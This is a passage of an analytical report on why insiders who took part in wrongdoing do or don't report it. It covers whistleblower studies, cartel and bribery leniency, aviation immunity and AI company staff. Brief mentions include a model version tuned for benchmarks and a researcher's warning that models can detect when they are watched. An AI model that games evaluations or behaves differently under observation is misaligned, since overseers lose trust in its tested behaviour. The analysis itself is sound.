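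Dyck and colleagues attribute the employees' role to their access to information. Employees come across evidence of fraud in their ordinary work, while outsiders have to search for it. This difference could be greater at an AI company. Short sellers can study published accounts but not unpublished test results, and they have little to bet against if the company's shares are not publicly traded.

Rewards also seem to matter. Under the US False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Such cases are especially likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees uncovered 41% of the healthcare frauds, compared with 14% in other industries, a difference significant at the 1% level.

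Dyck and colleagues checked several other explanations. Healthcare did not have more frivolous lawsuits, so the rewards had not obviously encouraged false accusations. The difference also remained after they allowed for whether an industry was regulated and how many layers of management it typically had. But the sample contained only 27 employee whistleblowers, and healthcare may differ from other industries in ways nobody measured. The comparison also does not show whether rewards work as well on participants in the wrongdoing as on bystanders.

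Collier's *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes research by Zheng which finds that whistleblowing declines once rewards rise too high, because employees no longer receive the information they would need to report a problem. If managers respond to large rewards by telling only the people who must carry out the wrongdoing, fewer bystanders will know about it, and a reward scheme would depend more on participants to report it.

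The study also contains some direct evidence that legal exposure can push people to report. Seventeen of the 27 employees revealed their identity, and for six of them, or 35%, avoiding liability for the fraud seems to have been a motive. Only five had filed a lawsuit that could bring a reward. Some of the pharmaceutical whistleblowers described earlier had a similar motive. But reporting still carried risks at work, as 14 of the 17 said they had been fired, had resigned under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly.

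Reporting fraud also hurt auditors' business. Half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with 14% to 15% of auditors who did not expose the fraud at their client. Nor did those who exposed fraud win significantly more new clients. Even so, the share of frauds that auditors uncovered rose from 6% to 24% after the scandals at Enron and WorldCom. By then, a new auditing standard had increased their responsibility for finding fraud, and the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had shown what could happen to a firm that approved false accounts. This fits the idea that people report more when silence becomes riskier, although Congress also changed how companies hire auditors in the same period.

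### Participants among known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker's dataset, published in March 2026, is unusual because it records whether each whistleblower was complicit. Beri and Baker took their 30 cases from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. The researchers spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work.

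Six of the 30 had clearly been complicit and four more had an uncertain role, which gives the earlier range of 20% to 33%. With such a small sample, chance could widen the range to roughly 10% to 50%. Even so, the six cases refute the claim that participants never report.

Fame could bias the figure in either direction. A participant who quietly makes a deal with prosecutors may never appear on a list of notable whistleblowers, while a repentant insider may make a better news story than a bystander. Beri and Baker suspect that fame explains why only 13% of the whistleblowers sought anonymity.

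One participant's report may also prompt others to come forward. The clearest example is Bradley Birkenfeld, the Swiss bank whistleblower described earlier. His lawyer, Stephen Kohn, told the Toronto conference that after Birkenfeld's report, 50,000 Americans who feared detection turned themselves in. But Kohn represents whistleblowers and argues for larger rewards, and the wider case against the bank may have frightened its clients as much as the report did. Still, the sequence fits the models in which one person's report makes silence riskier for everyone else.

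### The missing denominator

Everyone in Beri and Baker's sample reported. To learn whether insiders who took part in wrongdoing report less often than other insiders, a researcher would also need to know how many in each group kept quiet.

Suppose a sample contains 30 whistleblowers, 8 of whom took part in the wrongdoing they reported. The table gives three invented populations of insiders who knew about wrongdoing, each of which would produce this sample.

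| | Participants who knew | Other insiders who knew | Participants who reported | Other insiders who reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population A | 400 | 1,100 | 8, or 2% | 22, or 2% |
| Population B | 200 | 2,200 | 8, or 4% | 22, or 1% |
| Population C | 1,600 | 550 | 8, or 0.5% | 22, or 4% |

In population A, involvement makes no difference. In population B, participants are four times as likely to report as other insiders, and in population C they are one-eighth as likely. Someone who saw only the 30 whistleblowers could not tell which population they came from.

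The general rule compares two shares. Let s be the share of whistleblowers who were participants, and k the share of participants among all insiders who knew. The participants' reporting rate, divided by that of other insiders, is then

[s / (1 − s)] ÷ [k / (1 − k)].

Participants report less often than other insiders who knew if their share of those insiders (k) is larger than their share of the whistleblowers (s), and more often if it is smaller. With Beri and Baker's range of 20% to 33% for s, participants would be between a quarter and half as likely as the others to report if k were 50%, and 2.25 to 4.5 times as likely if k were 10%.

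Nobody has a good estimate of k. Dyck and colleagues think, from general impression rather than a count, that few frauds can happen without the knowledge, and often the support, of several employees, but that most employees are not accomplices. They also warn that they do not observe the employees who knew and said nothing. Beri and Baker collected some information about whistleblowers' silent colleagues to help them judge motives, but found it too sparse and imprecise to publish.

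In the release-report example, an investigator could find part of the denominator by listing everyone who had opened the draft containing the missing test and noting which of them had signed the final report. Comparing the reporting rates of signers and non-signers would still not isolate the effect of involvement. The engineer knows that the omission was deliberate, while a colleague who glanced at the draft may not have noticed the omission at all. If participants usually know more, that knowledge could make them more likely to report, which would hide some of the deterrent effect of their guilt.

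### Whether involvement creates a duty to report

These studies describe what insiders do, while the philosopher Michael Davis's complicity theory, mentioned earlier, concerns what they ought to do. Davis's theory responds to the standard view, which philosophers associate with Richard De George. On that view, as Jing summarises it in *Speaking Truth to Power?*, members of an organisation must blow the whistle if doing so can reasonably prevent the harm that the organisation's wrongdoing would cause.

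In Davis's theory, the purpose of whistleblowing is to avoid complicity. CIO Wiki, a reference site, quotes his condition that an employee's work "will contribute … to the wrong if … she does not publicly reveal what she knows". The employee must also believe the wrongdoing is serious.

Davis thinks the standard view faces three paradoxes, which he calls burden, missing harm and failure. Whistleblowers often suffer badly, although morality does not usually require people to make large sacrifices to help strangers. Some reveal wrongs that cause no obvious harm, and many fail to prevent the harm they warn about. Complicity theory avoids these problems because people have a stronger duty to stop taking part in a wrong than to rescue others from it, and they can stop taking part even if the report achieves nothing else.

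His main test case is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the rocket boosters for the space shuttle Challenger. Boisjoly belonged to a task force on the rubber seals in the boosters' joints. Six months before the disaster, he warned in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order — loss of human life" (Michigan Public, 2026). Managers overruled the engineers' advice against launching in cold weather, and the shuttle broke apart in January 1986.

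Davis concentrates on Boisjoly's later testimony to the presidential commission that investigated the accident. The testimony could not save the crew, but if Boisjoly had helped his company give the commission a misleading account, he would have been complicit in falsifying the record.

Kline (2006), in *On complicity theory*, defends the standard view, arguing that the supposed paradoxes come from misunderstanding it or misreading cases such as Challenger and the Ford Pinto, a car at the centre of a safety scandal. The Challenger case can be read in terms of harm, since Boisjoly wrote his memo to try to prevent a disaster, and an accurate account of the accident could help prevent another.

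Kline's most serious objection is that complicity theory cannot explain why governments and the public encourage and protect whistleblowers, even though reports can damage a company's reputation and cost jobs. People outside the company have little reason to care whether an employee avoids taking part in wrongdoing, but a strong reason to want harm prevented. A defender of Davis could reply that involvement might explain why an employee must speak, while the prevention of harm explains why the law should protect her.

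The two theories disagree about some of the people in the release-report example. The safety evaluator's signature keeps misleading customers as long as the report is in use, so under Davis's theory she has a duty to speak even if she doubts anyone will listen. The engineer on another project who found the test log has contributed nothing, so under his theory she has no such duty, though on the standard view she might have one if her report could prevent a cyberattack.

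They could also disagree about a case in which the evaluator openly withdraws her signature and resigns without saying why. She might then have stopped contributing to the deception, but the customers would still not know about the failed test. Dyck and colleagues note that employees can often best protect their reputations by changing jobs quickly without blowing the whistle, which makes resigning silently tempting for participants.

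Jing describes a third view, from Ceva and Bocchiola, that whistleblowing is one of people's duties within an organisation and helps it correct its own failures. On this view, the evaluator's job would oblige her to report, whether or not she had signed. Jing objects that this depends on organisations already being transparent and working well.

A duty based on complicity could encourage participants to report only if they recognise it, and people who now see omitted tests as normal may not. Beri and Baker found moral motives in at least 87% of their cases, but that category does not separate remorse for one's own part from a wish to protect others. In a passage Posner quotes, Call and colleagues list avoiding complicity among the reasons people blow the whistle. An evaluator could feel strongly that her complicity obliges her to report and still stay silent because she expects to lose her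 job.

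## What happened when laws changed the penalty for participants who report

A law that changes the penalty for participants who report changes it for all of them, timid or brave. Researchers can then compare what happened before and after, which they cannot do with a list of known whistleblowers. But governments usually change several things at once, and most cartels and bribes stay hidden under both the old law and the new one.

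### Why a count of detected cartels can mislead

In 1993, the US Department of Justice began guaranteeing that the first firm to confess to a cartel would escape criminal prosecution. The European Commission adopted its own leniency programme in 1996 and in 2002 made immunity automatic for the first firm to confess. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of the truck maker MAN, which avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel with its competitors.

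The number of cartels that the authorities uncover depends on how many exist and what share the authorities find, and nobody can observe either. Comparing the number before and after such a change is therefore not enough to show its effect. The table shows invented figures for three possible effects of a new law.

| Effect of the law | Before | Soon after | Years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| It exposes and deters cartels | 10% of 100 cartels found: 10 | 20% of 100 found: 20 | 20% of 40 found: 8 |
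| It changes nothing | 10% of 100 found: 10 | 10% of 100 found: 10 | 10% of 100 found: 10 |
| It makes cartels harder to find | 10% of 100 found: 10 | 5% of 100 found: 5 | 5% of 160 found: 8 |

Years after the change, the authorities find eight cartels whether the law has succeeded or backfired. The two outcomes can be told apart only just after the change, because existing cartels have not yet had time to dissolve and new ones have not had time to form.

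Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, looked for this pattern in US cases. The data cover 207 cartels discovered between 1985 and 2005, according to *Cartel destabilization effect of leniency programs* (Borrell, García and colleagues, 2022). Discoveries peaked after the new programme began and then declined, which is consistent with the programme first exposing cartels and then deterring them. Miller allowed for economic growth, fines and the department's budget. But the study covers one reform in one country, and US sentencing guidelines had permitted much higher fines since 1991, so leniency may not explain the whole change.

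### Evidence from how long cartels last

Harrington and Chang (2009), in *Modeling the Birth and Death of Cartels*, suggest looking at the lifespan of discovered cartels instead. Suppose half of all cartels are fragile and last four years, while the rest are sturdy and last ten. If the authorities are equally likely to discover either kind, the discovered cartels last seven years on average. A tougher policy breaks up the fragile ones first, leaving only sturdy ones to be discovered, and the average rises to ten. A longer average lifespan soon after a reform can therefore be a sign that the reform is working.

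In the long run, a policy that makes detection more likely should also make the surviving cartels end sooner. This prediction is less certain for leniency, because lower expected fines can also encourage cartels, as in Motta and Polo's model.

In *Evaluating Leniency with Missing Information on Undetected Cartels*, Zhou (2011) applied this idea to 126 cartels that the European Commission discovered between 1985 and 2011. Cartels discovered soon after the 2002 reform tended to have lasted longer than those discovered before it, as the theory predicts. Because only five of the cartels had begun after the reform, Zhou used 40 American cartels to estimate the long-run effect.

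Borrell and colleagues used more data, covering cartels that the European Commission punished from 1969 to 2018 and that Spain's competition authority punished from 1995 to 2018. Spain introduced leniency in 2008, 12 years after the Commission, so each jurisdiction could serve as a comparison for the other. The researchers estimate that leniency roughly doubled the lifespan of detected cartels in the short run and halved it in the long run. Fines per firm also rose substantially, even though some firms paid little or nothing.

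These estimates may be too large. Both studies measure the short-run effect on cartels that began before a programme and ended after it, and such cartels would tend to be long-lived even if the law had no effect. Suppose one two-year cartel and one ten-year cartel begin every year. They last six years on average, but on any given date two of the short ones and ten of the long ones are active, and those twelve last about 8.7 years on average. The long-run estimate is biased towards short-lived cartels, because a Spanish cartel that formed after the 2008 programme could appear in data ending in 2018 only if it lasted less than about ten years. Statistical methods can correct for some of this, but both biases are in the direction the theory predicts.

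Other results are mixed. Borrell and colleagues describe a study by Brenner of 61 European cases, which found higher fines after the 1996 programme but not the predicted pattern in cartel lifespans. Two studies of South Korea found that detected cartels lasted longer at first, but only one found a clear fall later. Instead of studying detected cartels, Klein measured how strongly firms competed in industries across the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Competition was stronger where leniency programmes existed. Overall, the results support the view that leniency makes cartels less stable, but the studies differ on how much. Borrell and colleagues say they cannot tell whether leniency has strengthened undetected cartels.

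Leniency has persuaded cartel participants to report, whatever its effect on the number of cartels. *The future of leniency programmes* (Lapenta, 2023), a background paper for the OECD, cites a review of the European Commission's cartel decisions between 2006 and 2017, in which all but two investigations began with a firm seeking immunity. In Spain, 36 of 86 decisions between 2010 and 2022 relied on leniency applications.

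### Why fewer firms applied for leniency

Leniency applications in OECD countries fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021, according to Lapenta. The pandemic cannot explain the whole fall, because applications across a wider group of countries were already 42% lower in 2019 than in 2015. Applications then recovered, and the OECD (2025) counted 383 in 2023, more than in any year since 2016. They fell again by 20% in 2024, according to later OECD figures that exclude the United States. Based on the yearly changes in those later figures, applications were at about 36% of their 2015 level in 2020, 79% in 2023 and 63% in 2024.

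One suggested cause is that a firm that confesses may have to compensate its customers. Mondaq's legal commentary *The European Commission's Cartel Enforcement Policy and Practice* reports that leniency applications to the Commission fell markedly from 2014, the year of an EU directive on damages claims, and gives the directive and the lawsuits that followed as a likely reason.

Damages claims could deter a firm from reporting its cartel even when leniency waives the whole fine. Suppose a firm faces a fine of 100 and a 30% chance of discovery. Silence costs it 30 on average and reporting costs nothing, so it reports. If its customers would also claim 60 in damages once the cartel came to light, silence would cost 48 on average (0.3 × 160) and reporting would cost 60, so the firm would keep quiet.

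The timing only partly supports this explanation. Competition Policy International (2022) reports that the fall was faster in several places that had recently introduced private damages claims, but similarly steep in the United States, where such claims had existed for much longer. Damages alone also don't easily explain the recovery up to 2023, because customers could still sue.

Lapenta thinks that no single cause explains the fall in applications. Authorities that relied on confessions may have done less detective work of their own, making silence safer. Cartels may also have become more complex, which makes cooperating with the authorities more burdensome. Leniency may already have deterred many cartels, leaving fewer firms with anything to confess, although Lapenta cites studies suggesting that the share of cartels that stay undetected is high and has been stable for decades. The number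 of applications also doesn't measure their quality, and one well-documented confession can be more useful than several vague ones.

Firms that have committed more than one offence face a similar problem. Companies that rig bids for public contracts often bribe officials as well. *Expanding Leniency to Fight Collusion and Corruption* (2016), a FREE Policy Brief by Spagnolo, explains that reporting a cartel in return for immunity may also give prosecutors evidence of the firm's bribes. This risk can even hold the cartel together, because members can threaten to expose each other's bribery, which the leniency does not cover. The brief proposes a single place where a participant could report every offence and receive leniency for all of them. An engineer at an AI company might similarly get immunity from a safety regulator but still face a lawsuit from a customer who had relied on the release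 report.

### China's leniency for both sides of a bribe

In 1997, China made two main changes to its criminal law on bribery. It stopped punishing people who paid harassment bribes for things they were entitled to. It also offered reduced penalties to bribe payers and officials who confessed and cooperated. Payers had to confess before an investigation began. Officials could confess later, but only if the bribe was below a certain size.

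Perrotta Berlin and colleagues argue in *Economic Inquiry* (March 2026) that leniency for officials who take bribes could undo the benefit of leniency for the people who pay and then report them. Because the Chinese law was lenient to both, an official was more likely to keep his post and could take revenge on the person who had reported him. The economist Kaushik Basu had instead proposed in 2011 that governments legalise the payment of harassment bribes but punish officials who take them, perhaps more harshly than before.

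Suppose a citizen needs a permit worth 100 to her every year, and the official demands a bribe of 40 for it. The table compares her choices over two years, ignoring the small chance that the authorities discover the bribe themselves.

| Her choice | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays and keeps quiet | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Reports, and the official is replaced by another who demands a bribe | 100, because she gets her money back | 60 | 160 |
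| Reports, and the official stays and refuses the next permit | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A person who has paid a bribe reports the official if he will lose his job, but not if he will stay and punish her. The researchers also find that when bribes buy illegal favours, corrupt relationships can last under a wider range of conditions if both sides can receive leniency than if only the payer can.

The researchers collected figures on corruption cases from 1986 to 2010. An earlier version of the article, *Corruption and Asymmetric Sanctions* (Perrotta Berlin, Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2023), reports that convictions fell by about 30% around the time of the reform and did not recover. The fall remained when the researchers tried other statistical models.

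This fits neither of the changing patterns in the earlier table. If the reform had succeeded, convictions should have risen first. If detection had become worse, convictions should have fallen suddenly, then risen gradually as corruption spread. The researchers suggest that people who exchange bribes can adjust to a new law much faster than a cartel can, so a pattern based on slow adjustment may not apply.

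Their own theory does not easily explain the fall in convictions either. In their model, people in a lasting corrupt relationship do not report each other, so all convictions come from the authorities' own discoveries. If the reform had increased corruption and the authorities had worked as hard as before, convictions should have risen. The remaining explanations are that officials demanded fewer harassment bribes or that the authorities made less effort to pursue small ones.

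To choose between them, the researchers read a random sample of 171 court cases with 255 defendants.

| | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants in harassment-bribe cases | 12.5% | 8.8% |
| Defendants who received leniency | 37% | 64% |
| Average bribe, adjusted for inflation | 486,000 yuan | 1,306,000 yuan |
| Defendants sentenced to death | 18% | 9% |

The share of harassment bribes did not change significantly, so a fall in such bribes probably does not explain the drop in convictions. But the bribes that reached court were larger, and the officials who had taken bribes for illegal favours were more senior. The researchers conclude that the government had probably become more tolerant of small bribes, whether to save money, smooth business or concentrate on serious corruption.

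This interpretation is reasonable but not certain. The increase in the average bribe was significant only at the 10% level, and China's rapid economic growth could have made bribes larger anyway. Two of the researchers had read the figures differently in 2015, when they wrote in another FREE Policy Brief that the fall in convictions was consistent with the reform having deterred corruption. The Chinese case is therefore weak evidence that leniency for both sides discouraged reporting. The theory gives a good reason to expect this effect, but the fall in convictions probably had more to do with how hard the authorities were looking.

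### Italy's law for mafia members who testify

In 1991, Italy began to offer mafia members who testified against their associates police protection for themselves and their families, as well as shorter sentences. A shorter sentence alone is little incentive to someone who expects the mafia to kill his relatives, as it had killed Tommaso Buscetta's.

*Accomplice Witnesses and Organized Crime* (Acconcia, Immordino, Piccolo and Rey, 2014) modelled such a programme and compared Italian data from before and after the law. It found signs that the programme deterred crime and helped prosecutors, and that its success depended on how efficient the courts were. These findings agree with the research on cartels and extend it to people who risk their lives by reporting.

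The timing makes it hard to isolate the law's effect. In 1992, the Sicilian mafia murdered the anti-mafia judges Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino. The government then sent soldiers to Sicily and imposed much stricter prison conditions on mafia bosses. These measures could have reduced crime and encouraged testimony even without any change in sentencing. Leniency was also not always necessary, since Buscetta had begun to testify in 1984, seven years before the law.

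The programme also gave criminals a reason to accuse others falsely or to reveal what they knew a little at a time. In 2001, Italy made the offer less generous by requiring witnesses to disclose everything important within 180 days and to serve at least a quarter of their sentence before release. These rules also made their testimony easier to believe.

### Immunity for honest mistakes in aviation

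A pilot who flies at the wrong altitude has usually not conspired with anyone, and the regulator wants to hear about the mistake mainly so that other pilots can avoid it. A crash in December 1974 prompted the American reporting system. A TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

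The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to send admissions to the agency that could punish them, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports, through what is called the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes the names before it shares what it learns.

If the FAA discovers a violation by other means, it can still record it, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days. This immunity applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the pilot had no other violation on record in the previous five years. Reporting therefore has almost no downside for the pilot, and it becomes valuable only if the FAA finds out anyway.

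NASA says it received about 400 reports a month in the early years and more than 7,000 a month recently. Immunity cannot explain all of this growth, because the number of flights has risen and many reports now arrive through separate programmes run by airlines. No good count of reports exists from before the system began, so the American figures show that people use it but not how many would have reported without immunity.

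The comparison is clearer in Denmark, where air traffic controllers seldom reported their own mistakes before 2001 because they could be punished and journalists could obtain the reports. A law passed that year made reporting compulsory, kept the reports confidential and protected people from punishment if they reported within 72 hours. The protection did not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or the use of drugs or alcohol. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, reports to Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, rose from about 15 in the year before the new system to more than 900 in its first year.

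An increase of that size is very unlikely to be chance, but immunity was only one part of the change. Controllers could now be fined for failing to report, their names were better protected, and Naviair encouraged them to describe minor events they would once have ignored. The figures show that these changes together increased reporting, but not whether immunity alone would have done so.

More reports do not necessarily mean more safety. Danish reports of aircraft flying too close together rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50, almost certainly because people were more honest, not because flying got worse. NASA warns that its own reports do not show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to report. Fatal accidents on American airlines have become far rarer since the 1970s, but in that time airlines also improved their training and installed equipment that warns pilots of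 high ground and nearby aircraft. The reports have helped people find and correct particular dangers, but nobody has established how many accidents this prevented.

### Immunity for crimes and immunity for mistakes

Cartel leniency and aviation immunity both remove a penalty from someone who reports, but they rely on different motives.

| | Cartel leniency | Aviation immunity |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct covered | Deliberate and illegal | Mostly unintended |
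| Who escapes the penalty | Only the first firm escapes entirely | Everyone who reports in time |
| Main use of the report | To punish the other participants | To warn other people |
| Effect on colleagues | Each has reason to distrust the others | A report need not harm anyone |

The aviation rule tries to remove the threat of punishment for everyone involved. If only the first pilot to report a shared mistake escaped punishment, as under the cartel rule, each pilot would have reason to blame the other, and the truth about what went wrong might be lost. Protecting everyone would not help against a cartel, because firms could collude and then all confess without being punished. The cartel rule instead uses the risk that one member will report the others to break up the group.

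Aviation immunity also weakens deterrence less than cartel leniency does, because a firm can plan a cartel with leniency in mind, while a pilot does not plan a mistake. But the aviation rule works only if someone can tell mistakes from deliberate acts. In the release-report example, the engineer left out the cyberattack test on purpose, so an aviation rule would not protect him, and he would need something closer to cartel leniency. A safety evaluator who had signed the report without noticing that the test was missing would be in the pilot's position. The example's evaluator is harder to classify, because she knew that the test had disappeared and did not ask why. If she cannot predict whether an investigator would call that a mistake or a cover-up, a promise of immunity for honest mistakes may not be enough to persuade her to report.

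## What AI company staff have said, and who has stayed silent

Cartel members and pilots usually report to escape a penalty. Staff at AI companies often have no legal penalty to fear, but they can lose their shares, jobs and reputations. Some former employees also had to promise silence to keep money they had already earned.

### Shares, contracts and authorship

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at $83 each. At that price its staff held about $232 billion, an average of roughly $44 million for each of about 5,300 employees, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. The holdings are very uneven. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimates that 96% of employees have more than $1 million. Sacra, a research firm, counts only about 2,800 current and former employees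 with at least $1 million in vested (fully earned) equity. OpenAI was also planning to list within a year, according to a New York Times report that The Irish Times republished in September.

In the corporate frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, share prices fell by an average of 20% around the time the fraud was revealed. If Anthropic's shares fell that much from the listing price, the average employee would lose $8.8 million on paper but still be rich. A fall of that size made the stock options in the earlier example worthless, but Anthropic's option holders would lose only about a fifth of their gain because they pay an average of just $2.91 per share.

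The effect also depends on when staff can sell their shares. Anthropic let employees sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and another 35% after the company's next results. For later sales, most need a plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must then wait 60 days, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. An employee who learns of a hidden test failure therefore cannot sell everything before the news comes out, so she has a reason to keep the failure hidden for longer. But once she has sold a few million dollars' worth of shares, she can afford to lose her job.

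*Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*, in International Business Times UK, reports Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, as saying that very few employees had left Anthropic and that staff understood what they could give up by leaving. This is evidence that shares keep people in their jobs, not that they keep them quiet. Like the options in Call and colleagues' study, the shares also give staff who took no part in wrongdoing the same reason to stay silent as those who did.

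OpenAI used to put even vested equity at risk. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing researcher, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. He risked losing nearly $2 million, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI insiders, says this was 85% of his family's net worth. It cites a post on the forum LessWrong, which said that such agreements had bound more than 500 former employees and that only five had publicly confirmed their release.

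These agreements gave OpenAI a one-sided hold over people, like the hold gangs get by demanding a confession from new recruits, except that OpenAI's came from money. They bound someone who had done nothing wrong as tightly as someone who had hidden a test result. The silence of former OpenAI staff before 2024 is therefore poor evidence about whether shared guilt keeps people silent.

Confidentiality agreements are a separate obstacle to reporting. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Employees can say that AI is dangerous without revealing anything confidential, but they can't report that a colleague deleted a particular test without disclosing what happened inside the company. Such agreements could therefore push even innocent staff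 towards general warnings.

After the exit agreements came to light, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. AIWI's *AI Companies* compared six leading AI companies and found that only OpenAI had made its policy public. In a survey of companies by the Future of Life Institute (2025), xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said its policy was private because it applied only to employees. OpenAI had revised its policy by January 2026, and press coverage quoted by AIWI credited OpenAI with at least partly addressing eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* objects that OpenAI's reporting channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. That conflict is most worrying for an employee who took part in the wrongdoing, because her report could contain admissions that the company might later use against her.

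Staff have other reasons to doubt that speaking up is safe. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the case discourages others from speaking up because almost nobody can prove whether it was retaliation. A month later, an anonymous source said that OpenAI had built a version of ChatGPT that searched staff messages, emails and documents to identify who had access to leaked information.

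Shares and contracts affect nearly everyone at a company, but personal authorship affects some people more than others. A researcher who criticises a model she trained is also criticising her own work, and an evaluator who disowns a safety report must explain why she signed it. Nobody appears to have counted the AI staff in either position, so the best evidence comes from those who have spoken.

### Named staff and general fears

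Two researchers, both described by Scripps News as having worked on safety, resigned publicly in February 2026. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and wrote in The New York Times that advertising in ChatGPT could lead the company to influence users in ways nobody knows how to prevent. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril" and that it was hard to make sure an organisation's values governed its actions. Hitzig was warning about what advertising might lead to, and Sharma's letter, as reported, did not identify a particular failure.

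Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Over three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, he had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought their safety work was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, though he did not call it fake. He had helped to build the kind of system he was warning about, so his case is hard to reconcile with a simple claim that involvement keeps people silent.

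Coxon also gave up money by leaving Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still held equity in OpenAI, which he had criticised just as sharply. But he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that companies under pressure would do so in future, so he was not confessing to having done it himself.

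His post did describe his colleagues' private views. He wrote that executives and senior researchers who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports. He named nobody, and Evan Hubinger, one of the most senior researchers at Anthropic, then agreed with him openly. Hubinger leads the company's work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic was not clearly on track to solve the alignment of superintelligence.

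Hubinger came closer than Coxon to admitting a shortcoming in his own field, and he did so while still employed. According to CNN's *'Gambling with our lives'*, he soon added that Anthropic acknowledges the concern in its own risk report but considers present models unlikely to gain such power. His admission was about an unsolved problem, which nobody accused him of hiding.

Other current employees then spoke out. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. Daniel Selsam, another OpenAI researcher, warned that models can increasingly detect when people are watching them, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned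 AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments.

The New York Times also spoke to a dozen unnamed employees across the leading companies. In one group chat, an Anthropic employee wrote that Coxon had only said publicly what "we've all been saying". Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns for regulation, attributed the earlier reticence to a fear of seeming too alarmist. People who have done nothing wrong can also have this fear for their reputation.

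Going first brings an advantage in a leniency race, but at the AI companies the first speaker took the greatest risk and made it safer for others to follow. Coxon wasn't strictly the first, since nearly 1,400 AI company employees had signed an open letter in July asking the US government to regulate the technology, but they shared the risk by signing together.

General warnings are also fairly safe because the companies' leaders issue them too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that AI could do grievous harm, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development a few days after Coxon resigned. An employee can repeat such a warning without accusing a manager of anything. It would be much riskier to say publicly that a manager had approved a misleading release report.

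Palisade Research, a nonprofit, has since recorded 22 interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and published 12 of them under the speakers' names. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes several interviewees who talk openly about human extinction. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more and says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the danger.

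Nanda's reason for staying is unrelated to fear of exposure. Ashforth and Anand might wonder whether such reasons also make it easier to take part in something risky, but an outsider cannot tell a sound reason from a rationalisation just by hearing it. One of the speakers, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, invites viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts and that safety teams are overrepresented, so the interviews do not show how common these views are.

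### Specific accusations from unnamed insiders

More specific accusations have often come from people who hid their names. AIWI has published 22 cases from AI and technology companies, 6 with named whistleblowers and 16 with anonymous ones. It did not ask the companies to confirm the accounts. Three of the anonymous cases, described in AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, involve people who probably worked close to the problem:

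- **OpenAI, April 2025:** eight people familiar with safety testing, including someone who had tested the o3 model, said that the company had cut evaluations from months to days.
- **Meta, May 2025:** engineers were the source of reports that Meta had entered a specially optimised version of its Llama 4 model in public benchmarks, instead of the version that people could use.
- **xAI, September 2025:** more than 30 current and former annotation workers described users' requests for child sexual abuse material, which the chatbot Grok had sometimes produced.

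The Meta case most resembles the invented release report, because the published results could mislead anyone who relied on them. AIWI does not say whether the engineers who spoke had prepared the optimised version or only heard about it, so they could have been participants or bystanders.

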